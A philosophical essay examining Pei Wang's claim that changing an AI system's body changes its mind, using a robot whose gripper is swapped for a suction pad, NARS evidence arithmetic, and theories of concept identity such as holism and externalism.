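# Whether changing an AI system's body changes its mind: embodiment, context and the identity of learned concepts

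## The claim that a changed body means a changed mind

Embodiment is the idea that the body of a thinking system helps determine how it thinks and what it thinks about. Psychologists and philosophers developed the idea mostly for humans. In artificial intelligence it applies to robots, and arguably also to programs without limbs. In the conference paper *Embodiment*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2009) gave the idea an unusually general form. In Wang's version, the meaning of a concept depends on what a system has experienced and what it can do, so any change to the system's body changes its mind to some degree.

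Suppose a robot with a camera and a two-fingered gripper has learned, over many attempts, what handles look like and that it can open a drawer by closing its fingers round the handle and pulling. An engineer then replaces the gripper with a suction pad, leaving the camera and every number in the robot's memory unchanged. The pad needs a smooth, flat surface, so it works very poorly on a thin, bent handle. On most drawers it will work best on the blank front panel, where the handle gets in the way. Does the robot still have the concept of a handle that it had before the change?

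Suppose a robot that has learned to use handles is given a different body. It can still pick out every handle in a photograph, which is evidence that its concept of a handle is the same. But most of what it had learned to do with a handle no longer works, which is evidence against this.

The word "concept" is part of the difficulty. A concept is a reusable component of thought that a system uses to classify things and draw inferences about them. Its content is what it is about, in this case handles. A representation is an internal state that carries information the system uses, such as the pattern of activity in the robot's neural network when a handle comes into view. In *Concepts*, the philosopher Shea (2024) distinguishes a concept, which is a representation that refers to things in the world, from the "conceptions" a thinker stores with it, which cover how those things typically look,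 remembered examples, what the things are for and what one can do with them. Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep one as a pet draw on different conceptions but may still use the same concept. In Shea's terms, the suction pad has invalidated part of the robot's conception of handles, but this leaves open whether the robot has also lost the concept.

### The argument in five steps

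Wang concluded that "any change in the system's body will more or less change the system's mind". The reasoning fills only a few lines of the paper. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Bodies differ in what they can sense and do, and in how sensitive and efficient they are at it.
2. Systems with different bodies therefore have different experience, even in the same environment.
3. The meaning of a concept depends on the system's experience with it and on the possible operations related to it.
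4. So a change of body changes the meanings of the system's concepts.
5. A change in those meanings is a change of mind.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which comes from Wang's experience-grounded semantics. This theory defines meaning and truth-value as functions of a system's experience, and Wang built it into a reasoning program called NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System). Anyone who holds that "handle" means handles, whatever its user can do with them, will reject step 3, which leaves step 4 unsupported.

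Step 3 also contains two routes from body to meaning, and they work at different speeds. When the engineer tightens the last screw, the robot has had no new experience. If its concept has already changed, the cause was the change in which operations are possible. If only experience can change the concept, it shifts over the following days as failed pulls accumulate, and a robot with its learning switched off would never change its concept, however badly the pad worked. The 2009 sentence covers both routes without separating them.

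The premises also don't support the word "any". Wang wrote that different bodies *usually* have different sensors and operators. A coat of paint or a replacement camera of the same model changes the body but need not change the system's experience or operations, and the argument doesn't show that such a change affects the mind. The premises support a narrower claim, that a bodily change alters meanings to the extent that it alters what the system can experience or do.

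The fifth step, which Wang left unstated, depends on what "mind" means. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an undated online chapter in which Wang restates the theory, divides a mind into its content (the beliefs and concepts it has acquired) and a core design that all minds of this kind share. The content depends on the body, while the core is largely independent of it. A changed mind in this sense has different beliefs and concepts, but it can still reason by the same rules and be as intelligent as before.

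### Robots, dictionaries and laptops

Wang was arguing against people who thought that artificial intelligence had to move into robots. The roboticist Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, had attacked the older practice in which a machine builds an internal model of its surroundings, plans inside the model and only then moves. Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s, worked that way and was very slow. Brooks's own robots kept reading their sensors and used the world as its own model. Brooks gave two reasons why intelligence needs a body. First, only a system with a body has shown that it can cope with the real world, because its designer can't assume away the hard parts in physical experiments. Second, the symbols inside a system have meaning only if physical grounding gives them a place to "bottom out". Brooks still makes this case in a recent post, described by Wladawsky-Berger (2026),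 which remarks that "embodied AI" is having its moment.

The second reason is the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad had set out the year before in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The problem is how the symbols in a system can have meaning for the system itself, and not just for the people who interpret them. Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters. Codebreakers can do something close to this because they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with neither, even if the learner also had the whole of Chinese literature.

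Harnad proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses. The system keeps analogue copies of what reaches its sensors, learns to filter out the features that distinguish one category from another, and attaches names to the results. Once "horse" and "stripes" have meaning in this way, "zebra" can be defined by description, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Adding cameras and other peripheral devices is not enough, because picking out the right objects is most of the problem. Harnad left motor skills out of this account, while granting that they matter as much as perception. If only the sensory account is applied to the handle example, the robot's concept is grounded through its camera, so swapping the gripper leaves that grounding unchanged. But *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) observes that people can make a thumbs-up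 with their eyes closed because they have grounded the gesture in how it feels to make it, which suggests that the gripper could matter too.

Wang rejected the view, encouraged by both lines of thought, that a program on an ordinary computer has no body. A laptop's keyboard and touchpad are its sensors, its screen and speaker are its effectors (the devices through which it acts), and its network connection serves as both. These differ from a robot's devices in the type and range of signals they handle, but the person typing is as real as the floor a robot drives on. Wang conceded to Brooks that human users are tolerant. They learn what input a program will accept and wait while it works, whereas a floor does not adjust to a robot. The demand for a "real world" is essentially a demand that a system work with uncertain knowledge and limited time, and a program on a laptop can meet or fail that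 demand just as a robot can.

Embodiment then means behaving according to experience. Traditional symbolic programs have bodies, as every running system does, but they don't behave this way. If the symbol "Garfield" means only a certain cat, its meaning is the same whether or not the system can see or touch the cat. In NARS, "Garfield" means whatever the system's experience has linked to it, such as "cat", "comic strip" and "lazy". With a camera and touch sensors, the links will come to include images and textures. Wang expected the name to have different but overlapping meanings for NARS on a laptop and NARS in a robot.

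Wang replied to the dictionary argument that a dictionary is static, while a system that converses in Chinese gets feedback on what it produces. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) had also argued that a term's meaning consists in relations formed through the system's interaction with its environment, and does not reduce to the meanings of other terms. This would probably not satisfy Harnad. Feedback constrains which symbols go together, but if a system's whole experience is sentences, its symbols still connect only to other symbols. Wang in effect denies that this is a defect.

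Others had defended software agents against Brooks without redefining embodiment. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, recommended them because they are cheap to experiment on and spare researchers the mechanics of perception and movement. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described one whose effectors included file transfer and mail and whose sensors were the internet search services of the day. Its designers built it to take on new services as they appeared, and by Wang's definition each one gave it a slightly different body.

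Critics have objected that Wang's criterion counts too many systems as embodied. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) points out that most technology has a physical form, and reserves embodiment for systems whose body is the means and basis of their experience. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, agree with Wang that moving through physical space is nothing special, but they consider merely having a body trivial as well. They call a system embodied if it continually helps determine its own body's function, design and integrity, at the risk of its own destruction. The robot with the handles does not meet this definition before or after the swap, because an engineer chose both hands, though it meets Wang's criterion both times, provided that it learns from what happens to it.

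The first two steps require only that a different hand gives the robot different experience. Someone can accept that and still refuse to call the robot embodied, so this section doesn't need to settle the dispute over the word.

### Four kinds of change

"Change of body" covers several operations that an engineer would never confuse, and the argument does not apply to them equally.

One is a change of host hardware, the machine that runs the computation. The engineer copies the robot's control program to another computer and leaves the camera and arm unchanged. Wang partly retracts the 2009 claim for this case in his own restatement. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, plain NARS behaves independently of its body as long as the body lets it use its formal language in full. A much slower machine might still make a difference, since NARS has limited time and consults only part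 of what it has stored about a concept each time. But that difference would come from speed, and two machines of equal speed should give the same mind.

Changing the sensors is different because it changes what the robot can learn. If an ultrasonic rangefinder replaces the camera, nothing the robot learns from then on will include colour or the shine of metal. Wang calls the signals that a channel can register its "alphabet". A new sensor has a new alphabet, which may not be able to express the old patterns.

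The suction pad is a change of effector, but it affects perception as well as operations. A gripper that reports how far its fingers have closed also measures the thickness of whatever it holds, and the pad cannot do this. *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that many observations require an action first, so changing an effector will often remove some sensing too.

Finally, the engineer can leave the whole body alone and change the deployment setting: the tasks, users, instructions and tools among which the system works. The robot with its original gripper moves from a kitchen to a workshop, where the handles belong to hammers and saws and nothing opens when it pulls. By step 3 its concept of a handle should shift here as well. Wang says outright that meaning changes with time and context, because new experience keeps arriving and because the task in hand affects which links the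 system consults. So the theory gives the body no special standing. A new job can do what a new hand does, and might do more of it. (Software tools fall on both sides of the line: a program that gains a calendar tool has acquired an effector and a new setting at once.)

### A weak claim and a strong one

The phrase "more or less" in Wang's sentence is loose enough to allow a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, something in the system's concepts changes whenever its experience or operations do. The robot's concept of a handle loses some links and gains others, but it remains a concept of handles. On the strong reading, a different concept replaces the old one, perhaps under the same label.

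The weak claim is close to certain given step 3, but it is also mild. If meaning consists of links, then changing any link changes the meaning, and even reading a sentence about Garfield does that. Most of Wang's wording fits the weak claim, including the remark that the laptop's and the robot's meanings "may have overlap". *A General Theory of Intelligence* makes a stronger claim, that systems with incompatible sensors and operations may share few beliefs or concepts even in the same physical world. But that passage compares systems that learned with different bodies, so it does not show that a system that learned with one body loses its concepts when given another.

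Getting from the weak claim to the strong one requires a measure of how much change makes a concept a different one, and Wang gives none. Without one, the strong claim applies too widely. Links shift from hour to hour in a system that learns, even when its body stays the same. If every shift made a new concept, neither the robot nor a person would ever have the same concept of a handle from one day to the next. Wang accepts that no two people have identical conceptual systems, but notes that they understand one another because they live in the same world and share some of their experience. That is a good reason not to treat every difference in links as a difference of concept, but it leaves open which differences should count.

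Suppose the engineer puts the old gripper back after a week. If the robot opens the first drawer it tries, it had kept what it learned about handles, and it is hard to maintain that the concept had gone. A defender of the strong reading could say that the concept left and returned with the gripper, as the possible operations did. The robot would behave the same way on either description, so its success with the drawer is not evidence for one over the other. If the robot fumbles, a week of learning with the pad has overwritten something, and the next questions are how much, and whether the robot can still tell a handle from a hinge.

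## How meaning can depend on experience and possible operations

A week with the suction pad overwrites more or less of what a robot has learned, depending on how the robot stores it. NARS, Wang's reasoning program, stores what it learns as sentences, each with a pair of numbers, and the rules that change the numbers are simple enough to work through by hand. So for this one system, we can say quite exactly how a new camera or a missing gripper affects a concept.

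### Links and evidence

NARS exchanges sentences with the outside world in a formal language, Narsese. The simplest sentences join two terms with an arrow, as in "raven → bird", which means roughly that a raven is a kind of bird. Wang calls this relation inheritance. Every term inherits from itself, and inheritance is transitive, so if raven → bird and bird → animal, then raven → animal.

The extension of a term contains the terms that inherit from it, and its intension contains the terms it inherits from. For a system that has been given only those two sentences, the extension of "bird" contains "raven" and its intension contains "animal" (both also trivially contain "bird" itself). The two sets together are the meaning of the term, so a word that has never occurred in the input has no meaning for the system. The first sentence that uses the word gives it a little meaning, and later sentences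 add more. The program stores its information about each term in a single unit, which Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, calls a concept.

Few links in real experience hold without exception, so Wang counts the evidence for and against each one. The statement "S → P" holds completely when every term in the extension of S is also in the extension of P, or equivalently when every term in the intension of P is also in the intension of S. Each term in the extension of S, and each in the intension of P, is therefore a test of the statement. Terms that pass are positive evidence and terms that fail are negative evidence. With Sᴱ for the extension of S and Sᴵ for its intension, the amounts are:

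w⁺ = |Sᴱ ∩ Pᴱ| + |Pᴵ ∩ Sᴵ|

w⁻ = |Sᴱ − Pᴱ| + |Pᴵ − Sᴵ|

w = w⁺ + w⁻

If the system knows that cats are furry and catch mice, and that Garfield is furry but doesn't catch mice, it has one piece of evidence for "Garfield → cat" and one against. Things outside the relevant sets don't count as evidence. For example, a green shirt is no evidence about whether ravens are black. It seems to be evidence in standard predicate logic, because "all ravens are black" is equivalent there to "all non-black things are non-ravens".

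Two numbers summarise the evidence. Frequency is the share of it that is positive, f = w⁺/w. Confidence compares the evidence so far with a fixed amount k of evidence still to come, c = w/(w + k), where k is usually 1. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, calls k the "evidential horizon" and treats it as a parameter of the system's personality whose best value is hard to determine. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, uses the same two formulas.

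Wang's example is "raven → black-thing" with a frequency of 9/10 and a confidence of 10/11. The system believes the statement as if it had tested it ten times and got nine positive results. It need not have run any tests, because a user may have entered the statement with those numbers or the system may have inferred it from other beliefs. Counting ideal cases only defines the unit for measuring evidence, much as a standard metre defines the unit of length.

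Confidence measures how stable the frequency is against the next k units of evidence. It is not the probability that the statement is true or that the frequency is about right. After a single positive case, one negative case would cut the frequency from 1 to 0.5, but after ten cases, one more can't change it much.

### Garfield with and without a camera

Wang lists four things that a purely verbal NARS might connect with Garfield: cat, cartoon character, comic strip and lazy. He gives no numbers, but suppose the system has read descriptions of ten strips, treats Garfield's appearance in each as a special case of Garfield, and found him lazy in eight. With k = 1, the link from Garfield to "lazy" then has frequency f = 8/10 = 0.80 and confidence c = 10/11 = 0.91.

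An engineer now connects a camera, and the system watches ten cartoons. Garfield lies about in four and is busy stealing food in the other six. The revision rule adds up two bodies of evidence when they bear on the same statement. That gives 12 positive cases in 20, so f = 0.60 and c = 20/21 ≈ 0.95.

Confidence has risen even though the words and the pictures conflict. The rule should work this way, since the system has twice as much evidence as before, but it means that a rise in confidence doesn't show that the concept has stayed the same. When NARS chooses between competing answers, it combines frequency (f) and confidence (c) into an expectation, e = c(f − ½) + ½, which for Garfield's laziness falls from 0.77 to 0.60.

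Revision requires the two bodies of evidence to be separate. NARS checks this by comparing the serial numbers of the input sentences behind each belief. But if the same sentence arrives twice, NARS counts it as two inputs. If the camera had only shown the ten strips that the system had already read about, NARS would still have added ten cases. Some of what looks like the effect of a new sensor could therefore come from counting the same evidence twice.

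The camera also brings links that the verbal system could not have had. With two image patterns added, and again with invented figures, the concept looks like this:

| Garfield's link to | Before the camera (f; c) | After the camera (f; c) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.00; 0.91 | 1.00; 0.91 |
| cartoon character | 1.00; 0.91 | 1.00; 0.91 |
| comic strip | 1.00; 0.91 | 1.00; 0.91 |
| lazy | 0.80; 0.91 | 0.60; 0.95 |
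| image of an orange striped shape | none | 1.00; 0.91 |
| image of half-closed eyes | none | 0.80; 0.91 |

Four of the six links occur in both columns, an overlap of 0.67. Wang never computes such a figure for one concept at two times, but NARS has a similar rule for comparing two terms. Links that the terms share are evidence that they are similar, and links that only one of them has are evidence against it. If we treat "Garfield before" and "Garfield after" as two terms and ignore each term's link to itself, they are similar with a frequency of 4/6 = 0.67 and a confidence of 6/7 = 0.86. We can also account for the strength of the links by adding up the smaller frequency from each row and dividing by the sum of the larger ones, which gives 3.6/5.6 = 0.64.

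These figures depend heavily on how many patterns the vision software cuts the pictures into. With twenty patterns instead of two, the overlap would have been 4 in 24, or 0.17, even though the system would still have all four of its old links and only one would have changed in strength. By this kind of measure, the more the system learns about Garfield, the less its concept counts as the same one. It would be at least as reasonable to measure the share of old links that survive, which here is 100%.

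### When grasping stops working

Adding a camera to a NARS system mostly adds links, but losing a gripper is a different kind of change. To understand it, we need to know how NARS represents the operations it can perform.

As early as 1998 Wang, in *Grounding the Meaning of Symbols on the System's Experience*, pictured the system's knowledge as a network whose nodes could be sensors and operators as well as words. The 2010 specification works this out. An operation is an event that the system can bring about itself, and a typical belief about one has the form

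(condition, operation) ⇒ consequence

where the consequence comes later than the operation. The robot from the previous section would have a belief like "(handle in view, grasp and pull) ⇒ drawer open", with a frequency and a confidence that come from evidence in the way just described. The belief doesn't have to list every condition under which pulling works. It summarises a limited experience of pulling.

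Xu ran a very small version of such a system for 160 working cycles in a world containing a light, a button and food. During the first 80 cycles, it pressed the button or held off at random, and so learned that pressing while the light was on brought food. After that, it acted on its own goals. It used this belief to derive a desire to press from its desire for food. In Xu's illustrative figures, confidence falls from 0.9 for the desire for food to 0.8 for the desire to press. So a belief about an operation is part of what a term means to the system, and the system also uses it to turn a goal into an action.

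A component outside the inference engine carries out the action. According to the course notes *Artificial General Intelligence*, this is normally the host system (the "body") or a peripheral device. The engineer registers the available commands with NARS, along with some initial knowledge about them. The engineer with the suction pad therefore has two options, which affect the robot's beliefs quite differently.

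Suppose the engineer keeps the old command, so that "grasp and pull" now presses a suction pad against a thin bent handle. The robot's memory hasn't changed, so if pulling had opened the drawer in 18 of 20 cases, the belief still has f = 0.90 and c = 0.95. The robot then tries a drawer and expects it to open, but it doesn't. If each failure counts as one unit of evidence, the frequency falls to 0.86 after one failure and to 0.60 after ten. The expectation drops below one half only after the seventeenth failure.

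A robot with a longer history would take longer to adjust. One with 180 successes in 200 cases would need 161 failures to reach the same belief. A failure may also count for less than one unit of evidence. In one of Xu's simulations, the system pressed the button expecting a painful event that did not come. After this one failed expectation, it believed that pressing was followed by no pain, but its confidence was only 0.31, rising to 0.99 with further cases. By the formula for confidence, 0.31 corresponds to about 0.45 units of evidence. At that rate, the robot with 20 cases would need about 36 failures, not 17.

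NARS can change a belief faster when it treats the belief as true only for a certain time and new input differs sharply from it. The system can then mark the old belief as past and adopt the new one. Wang leaves open which of the two procedures applies when both could. For a robot whose hand has changed, marking the old belief as past seems more sensible, because that belief was accurate for the gripper but is no longer relevant.

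With gradual revision, the belief also never reaches zero. The robot attempts an action only if it looks both desirable and achievable enough, and the attempts stop once these estimates fall below the threshold. NARS gets no evidence about actions it doesn't take, so the belief stays at the value it had when the robot stopped trying.

Suppose instead that the engineer deletes the command "grasp and pull" and registers a new one, "apply suction". Strictly, Wang's theory does not cover this case, because the 2010 specification assumes that a system's list of operators stays constant, but the result seems fairly clear. The robot could no longer pull, so there would be no failed pulls to count against the belief, which would keep its values of 0.90 and 0.95. The belief would also still be correct, since the drawer would open if something did grasp the handle and pull. But the robot could no longer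 use it. Reasoning backwards from the goal of opening the drawer would still lead to grasping the handle, but the robot would have no command to carry that out. The belief may eventually disappear anyway, because NARS deletes beliefs that it finds no use for, as *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains.

### At the moment of the swap, and afterwards

Very little of this happens when the engineer finishes modifying the robot. The modification may change what an existing command does, which commands are available, and any initial knowledge the engineer supplies with a new command. The robot keeps every link it has learned for "handle", with the same numerical values. If meaning consists in experienced relations, as in the 2004 paper, the robot's concept of a handle stays the same until the first pull fails, apart from anything the engineer has added.

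Similarly, a new camera adds nothing to the meaning of "Garfield" until there is a picture to process. Unplugging it later would stop the supply of new evidence but would not remove any stored links.

The case for an immediate change in meaning rests on the 2009 clause about "possible operations". The 2010 specification gives it some support, because it allows that the meaning of an operation lies partly in what the operation does to the body and the environment. "Grasp" therefore changes meaning as soon as the gripper is removed. It is less clear that "handle" changes too. Its meaning depends on its stored link to "grasp", not on what "grasp" means, and removing the gripper leaves that link unchanged.

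The immediate change also fits badly with Wang's main reason for having this theory. He objects that rival theories explain what a word means to an outside observer, who can see both the system and the world, and not what it means to the system. But only the observer knows about a suction pad that the robot has never used. The best way to keep the clause is to take "possible operations" to be the ones on the system's own list. Deleting a command then changes the robot's concepts at once, because the system itself is different, while rewiring a command that stays on the list doesn't change them until the robot tries it. On this reading, the 2009 claim is still mostly about gradual change.

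### A shared core and replaceable devices

All of this assumes a sharp line between the part of the system that reasons and the parts that sense and act. *A General Theory of Intelligence* draws this line by calling any combination of NARS with tools or organs "NARS+". The NARS part is the same in every such system, apart from small differences in parameters such as k. The "plus" part may be a keyboard, an arm or an ultrasonic rangefinder.

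An interface module joins the two, translating commands from the core into signals for the effectors and sensor readings into Narsese. Sensors also count as operators, and questions in the core can trigger them, so the robot looks when it has a question that looking might answer. This fits the view that perception depends primarily on the perceiver, which Wang, Hahm and Hammer (2022) defend in *A Model of Unified Perception and Cognition*. The host handles fine control of motors and cameras. The core has no senses of its own and applies the same inference rules to sentences about pictures as to sentences about words.

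This design explains Wang's claim that plain NARS behaves the same way in any body that lets it use Narsese in full. The core receives all its information about the body as sentences with intervals between them, so a body can change the mind only by changing those sentences, their timing or the list of commands. If two grippers carry out the same commands, and their interface modules report the same results at the same intervals, the core cannot distinguish them, and its concepts will develop in the same way with either.

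The core measures time in its own inference cycles, not seconds. On a slower computer, fewer cycles pass between events, so the same afternoon in the same kitchen gives the core a slightly different experience. The limit therefore holds exactly only if the timing also matches.

Wang doesn't say how a body could fail to meet the condition. One possibility is an interface that passes statements and questions to the core but never goals. A NARS with such a body could learn about drawers and answer questions about them, but nobody could give it the goal of opening one. Such a body would restrict the core itself as well as what the core gets to know.

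The meanings of the inheritance arrow and related symbols are built into the inference rules, so they don't change with the system's body or experience. This also lets the system learn something from a sentence whose terms are all new to it, because the arrow connecting them already has a meaning.

It is harder to judge how well the division works with real devices, because Wang listed input and output channels among the parts of NARS still under development in 2025, and Xu's program had one button. The division is also a design choice. Engineers do not separate a core from an interface in a neural network that learns to turn camera images directly into motor commands, so an experimenter would have to find out whether anything in the network corresponds to either.

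### Discovery or definition

Step 3 of Wang's argument is the claim that meaning depends on experience and possible operations. In NARS, at least the part about experience is true because Wang defined "meaning" that way, not because of a finding about minds. The 2004 paper explicitly presents a normative theory of how a system should handle truth and meaning, not a psychological model of how people do, although Wang believes his theory is closer to human practice than the usual alternative.

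In model-theoretic semantics, a mapping fixed from outside the system assigns objects to words. *A Show of Two Semantics* compares this with Wang's own view, using a flower in a pot as the example. On the model-theoretic view, the meaning of "flower" is in the flower itself, whereas Wang locates it in the word's links to terms such as "plant" and "blossom".

If meaning is a set of links by definition, no experiment with a robot could count for or against that part of step 3. So far, Wang has only stated an intended use of the word "meaning" and has given no argument to someone who rejects the step.

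The best reply is that Wang had reasons for the definition, and that these can be good or bad. The links can explain why the robot treats "handle" differently from "hinge". A mapping from words to objects can't, because the robot has no access to it, though the designer may use it to interpret "handle". A system with incomplete knowledge also can never establish that a statement is true in the model-theoretic sense, since the next observation might overturn it. If it relied on that sense of truth, it would have no truth-values to reason with and no justification for induction, which it can't do without. A designer who wants a program to learn with incomplete knowledge therefore needs some notion of truth and meaning that the program can compute.

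If we define a concept's meaning as its links, we still have to measure how many of those links a new gripper changes, and how quickly. It could have changed all of them at once, but in NARS it changes a few, after many failed pulls.

I think that is enough to justify the definition as a tool, but not to show that the robot no longer has the same concept. Wang grants that the two kinds of semantics are "not really competitors". He leaves mathematics to the older kind, because the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on anyone's experience. So by his account, the engineer's changes wouldn't affect what the robot's arithmetic means. And if one word can have a fixed meaning for one purpose and a shifting one for another, a critic may ask why "handle" shouldn't have both.

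Wang would answer that "the same handles" is again an observer's description. But the robot recognises a handle through links between "handle" and certain image patterns. These links are inside the robot, and the new hand doesn't change them. Whether the robot still has the same concept depends on whether these links matter more than the outdated ones. NARS ranks links only by how useful they have been and how relevant they are to the current task.

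## When two systems have the same concept

The robot with the suction pad can still recognise a handle, but what it learned about pulling one is out of date. To decide whether it has the same concept as before, we need a rule for when two concepts are the same, and philosophers have proposed several. Step 4 of Wang's argument depends on which rule we choose, because under some of them a system's links can change while the content of its concepts stays the same.

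Step 3 makes meaning depend on experience and possible operations, but this doesn't show that every change in them changes meaning. The result of an election depends on every vote, yet one changed vote rarely changes the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) makes the same point about words. Even if the facts that determine our words' meanings are all interconnected, we need a further assumption to conclude that every change in those facts changes a meaning. Wang's definition supplies that assumption, because if meaning consists of links, different links are a different meaning. A critic can reject the definition and still accept that meaning depends on links in some way.

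### Rules that count links

Meaning holists hold that a word's meaning depends on all of its inferential links to other words. A change in the meaning of one word then changes the meanings of all the others, because chains of inference connect them, such as the chain from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". The view owes much to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that experience tests a statement only together with background assumptions, so a scientist can save the statement by giving up one of those assumptions. The philosopher Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, adds a reason from learning. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems, because nobody can define these words in terms the students already know.

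Holists also argue that because some of a word's inferential links must belong to its meaning, and nobody has found a principled way to tell which, all of them do. Block calls this a fallacy. It is like concluding that everyone is bald because nobody can say how many hairs separate a bald man from one who isn't.

Molecularists hold that only a few links count toward a word's meaning, such as those from "kill" to "cause" and "die". For "handle", a plausible choice is the link to "part by which one holds or moves a thing". The fact that pulling a handle opens a drawer would then be something the robot had learned about handles, not part of the word's meaning. This view requires a distinction between statements that are true purely because of what their words mean and statements that are true partly because of how the world is. Quine attacked that distinction, and although philosophers have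 since become more hopeful of drawing it, it remains controversial. A NARS robot's memory does not mark it. NARS does start compound terms off with something like a definition, but Wang counts any other information the system later receives about the compound as part of its meaning too.

David Lewis suggested a looser rule, which Block illustrates with the word "if". Suppose three inferences, A, B and C, are closely associated with it. Anything that satisfies at least two of them counts as meaning "if", so people can disagree about one inference and still mean the same thing by the word.

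Links may be the wrong thing to count. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, start from the premise that people understand endless new phrases by combining the meanings of the parts. Someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous has a link from "brown cow" to "dangerous", but it comes from neither "brown" nor "cow". Fodor and Lepore conclude that meanings can't be links, because links don't combine the way meanings do. If that is right, step 3 fails whether or not anyone changes the gripper. Block has replied that a holist can count "dangerous if it's a cow" among the links of "brown", and that refusing to do so already assumes holism is false. Wang gives up part of the premise, granting that in NARS the meanings of the parts only partially determine the meaning of a compound. That is a serious concession if Fodor and Lepore are right about how people understand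 new phrases, but it's at least consistent.

### Rules that count what a concept is about

Jerry Fodor's view, informational atomism, is that a concept's content is whatever the concept reliably tracks, regardless of its links to other concepts. Block notes that Fodor even allowed for a mind with only one belief. "Dog" means dog because dogs cause people to apply it. On this view, the robot's "handle" state means handle because handles activate it and hinges don't.

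The standard difficulty is explaining error. If the robot sometimes mistakes a towel rail for a handle, its state responds to handles and to some towel rails, so why doesn't it mean "handle or towel rail"? Fodor answered that towel rails trigger the state only because handles do, and not the other way round. Others held that the meaning depends on what triggers the state under ideal viewing conditions, or during the period when the system learned the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these answers convincingly keeps mistakes out of the meaning.

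Externalists hold that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that a different substance, XYZ, replaces H₂O. A person on Earth and their twin are alike inside, but "water" refers to H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. The twins could have had indistinguishable experiences, so if their words differ in meaning, Wang is wrong that meaning is a function of experience. Wang would presumably reply, as he does to other theories of reference, that only an outside observer could tell the difference.

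Twin Earth shows that reference can differ while everything inside stays the same. The robot case depends on whether a concept can keep its reference when much inside the robot changes. The encyclopedia article *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) retells an example of Saul Kripke's that fits this better. Suppose all you believe about Gödel is that he discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, but in fact a man named Schmitt discovered it and Gödel stole the work. You had still been thinking about Gödel, with a false belief, because your use of the name traces back to him. By analogy, a robot could be wrong about nearly everything it can do with handles and still be thinking about handles.

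The analogy is imperfect because a handle, unlike water, has no hidden composition for a word to refer to. The objects from which the robot learned "handle" were also metal bars and things that a two-fingered gripper can close round. Any object belongs to many kinds, so something in the learner has to determine which kind the concept refers to, and here it could have been the gripper. A robot that learned with a suction pad might have grouped the objects in the same kitchen differently. So the body may help to fix what a concept is about when it is first learned, even if a later change of body doesn't alter that.

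Two-factor theories keep both kinds of rule. A concept has a wide content, which is what it refers to, and a narrow content, which is closer to its role inside the thinker. The twins' concepts of "water" have the same narrow content but different wide contents. A robot with a new hand would be the reverse case, since its concept of a handle would have the same reference but a different role. Critics have asked what holds the two factors together. Fodor and Lepore, for example, asked why something couldn't have the inner role of "water" and refer to the number four. There is a fairly good answer for a robot with a camera, because the image patterns in the concept's inner role lead the robot to actual handles. Without the camera, the robot's history would have to explain the connection.

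### From changing one's mind to changing the subject

The main objection to holism is that it makes meaning unstable. In steps:

1. Every link of a concept is part of its content.
2. So two concepts have the same content only if all their links match.
3. Gaining or losing a belief changes the links of every concept in that belief, and so changes their content.
4. Those concepts occur in the links of further concepts, so the change spreads.
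5. No two thinkers have exactly the same beliefs, so no two share a concept.
6. Someone who accepts a claim and later rejects it has changed its content in between. What they reject is no longer what they accepted, and they have changed the subject without changing their mind.

Margolis and Laurence (1998), in *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, illustrate step 4 with an imaginary boy, Larry, who learns something new about feathers. His concept of a feather changes, and with it his concept of a bird, since he thinks of birds as feathered flying animals. He also believes that birds are animals, so "animal" changes, then "human", then "mommy". They were answering Eric Lormand, who had proposed that a concept has many separate meanings and that sharing one is enough. In Lormand's example, Larry's brother Moe, who may be blind, doesn't think of birds as feathered flying animals,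 but both boys think of a bird as a thing Mommy calls "a bird". That shared meaning also changes for Larry when his concept of mommy changes.

Wang's definition limits step 4, because the terms linked to "bird" in NARS are only strings of letters. When the system learns something about feathers, the entries under "bird" change only if it then infers something new about birds. A new gripper would therefore affect "handle" and "drawer" but not necessarily "Australia".

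The other steps still apply. Suppose that after many failed pulls the robot gives up the belief that pulling a handle opens a drawer. We would normally say that it had changed its mind about handles, but step 6 implies that it hasn't, because the belief it gave up contained a different concept. It's also hard to see how the failures could count against the old belief if they concern something else.

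This is especially awkward for Wang. To add this week's failures to last month's successes, NARS must treat "handle" as one term, although its meaning has changed by Wang's definition. It can do this because the term keeps its spelling when its links change, so in practice NARS keeps track of its concepts by label and not by meaning.

### Replies, and what similarity requires

Some philosophers in Quine's tradition accept this result and say there is no clear difference between changing a meaning and changing a belief. Fodor and Lepore object that psychology would then have no laws. For example, the law "The belief that one is in immediate danger causes release of adrenalin" refers to a belief that, according to holism, no two people share. Block answers that a law can cover beliefs without naming any of them. One such law is that, for any goal and any action, anyone who wants the goal and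 believes the action is necessary for it will try the action. This law holds for the robot with either hand, whether or not its concept of a handle has changed.

Two-factor theorists can explain disagreement by reference. The robot's new belief contradicts its old one because both are about handles. Akeel Bilgrami proposed considering only the beliefs that matter in a given conversation. If someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet, but it doesn't matter what either of you believes about sugar plantations. Wang similarly distinguishes a term's "current meaning" from its long-run "general meaning". On this approach, the robot keeps the same concept after the swap when its task is to find handles in photographs, but has a different one when its task is to open drawers. This describes the robot well, but anyone who wants a single answer has to say which task matters.

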